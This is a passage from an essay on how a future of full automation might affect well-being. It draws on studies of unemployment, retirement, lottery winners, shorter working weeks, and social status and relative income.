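In 2011 the researchers attributed the lasting harm of unemployment solely to the social expectation to work. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) say more cautiously that the loss of identity explains it "at least to some extent". The cautious version is easier to defend, because a pension is also more secure than unemployment benefit and comes without demands from a benefits office. The people in the study were about 61 on average, and most had worked for years. A 20-year-old who had never had a job, and never expected one, might feel very differently.

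People who retired from jobs were on average as satisfied afterwards as before, at about 7.2, but 31 per cent became more satisfied and 31 per cent less. Some people evidently lose something important when they stop work, and about as many are glad to stop.

Unemployment also seems to harm people's opinion of their lives more than their daily mood. Hetschko and colleagues cite a study of how people felt hour by hour, which found that unemployed people were sadder than people with jobs when doing similar things. But the unemployed spent more of the day on things they enjoyed, and their overall mood was about the same.

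### Lottery winners and shorter weeks

Lottery winners get the money without the stigma. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish players between 5 and 22 years after the draw and compared winners with similar players who had won little or nothing. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect hadn't faded after more than a decade. Their day-to-day happiness improved much less. But most winners in Sweden keep working, and their yearly earnings fall by only about 1 per cent of the prize. Most people in the OpenResearch cash trial also kept their jobs. The winners' satisfaction shows that people like having more money and a choice about working, which is different from having no job available.

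Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people keep their jobs but work less. They followed nearly 2,900 employees in six countries whose organisations moved towards a four-day week for six months without cutting pay. Burnout fell, and mental health and job satisfaction improved. Staff at 12 comparison companies showed no such change. The organisations that shortened their weeks had volunteered, so a shorter week was probably easier to arrange there than elsewhere.

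Daiga Kamerāde, Brendan Burchell and colleagues (2019) studied very short working hours using survey data on about 71,000 people in Britain. When people moved from unemployment or full-time parenting into a job of up to eight hours a week, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30 per cent. Working longer hours brought no further benefit. Russell's four-hour day, or even a one-day week, might therefore give people most of the mental health benefit of a job. The harm seems to come from going from one day of work a week to none, as people would under full automation.

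### If nobody had a job

All these people lived among others who had jobs, and the shame of joblessness seems to depend on that. Hetschko and colleagues cite studies from Britain, Germany, Australia and South Africa that found unemployment lowers people's satisfaction less where more of their neighbours are unemployed. Another study found a smaller gap in satisfaction between people with and without jobs in places where fewer voters supported cutting unemployment benefits. Danaher similarly thinks refusing to work looks selfish now because somebody else has to do the work, and would look reasonable if nobody had to.

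Marienthal is a difficult case for this view, since almost everyone there was in the same position and many still gave up. But the villagers were poor, and they could compare themselves with people in nearby villages. When the local secondary school set an essay on unemployment, 16 per cent of the children from those nearby villages wrote that they were glad their parents still had work.

The shame of being out of work would probably fade under full automation, but slowly. During a long transition, the first people to lose their jobs for good would be surrounded by people who still had one, and would still feel strongly that they were expected to work. Their shame would also depend on how the government paid them. A payment to everyone, like Alaska's dividend, doesn't mark anyone out as a failure, but a benefit that requires people to prove every fortnight that they have looked for work keeps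 reminding them that they are expected to have a job.

The loss of purpose is harder to judge, because no society has ever stopped needing its members' work. Retired people are an imperfect guide, because they can look back on their careers and their society still needs their children to work. The nearest historical example may be the rich who lived on rents. Russell credits this class with nearly all of what we call civilisation, but says that for each Darwin it produced a vast number of squires with no more intelligent interest than fox-hunting. The squires may have been perfectly happy, but they also had high status, partly because few other people could afford to be idle.

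### Status without jobs

Strangers can now roughly judge a person's social standing by their job. The philosopher Michael Sandel argues in Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice* that much of working people's anger is about prestige, which goes more to people who manage money than to people who make useful things. A basic income would not restore that respect, and might make its absence more obvious.

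Danaher expects people to care less about status once their security no longer depends on it, and points to amateur players who turn up every week with no prospect of fame. People could also have more ways to stand out. Suppose they were ranked separately in twenty activities, such as chess, gardening and singing, and their place in one ranking was unrelated to their place in the others. About 88 per cent would then be in the top tenth of at least one, compared with 10 per cent if there were a single ranking. This helps only if other people care about the activities. Some people would also be good at nearly everything, which would lower the share.

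Some people would also still be richer than others, and without wages hardly anyone could work their way up. People mind their relative position even when their own income stays the same. When the economists David Card, Alexandre Mas and colleagues told some University of California staff about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries, those who earned less than others in similar jobs became less satisfied and more likely to look for another job, while those who earned more were no happier.

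Abundance can't completely end competition between people, because some of the things they compete for are in fixed supply. If everyone's income doubled, people would bid up the price of houses by the sea, and the same families would end up living in them. But people probably compare themselves more with friends and neighbours than with billionaires. If nearly everyone lived on the same payment, those comparisons might hurt less, even as the owners of the machines became vastly richer.
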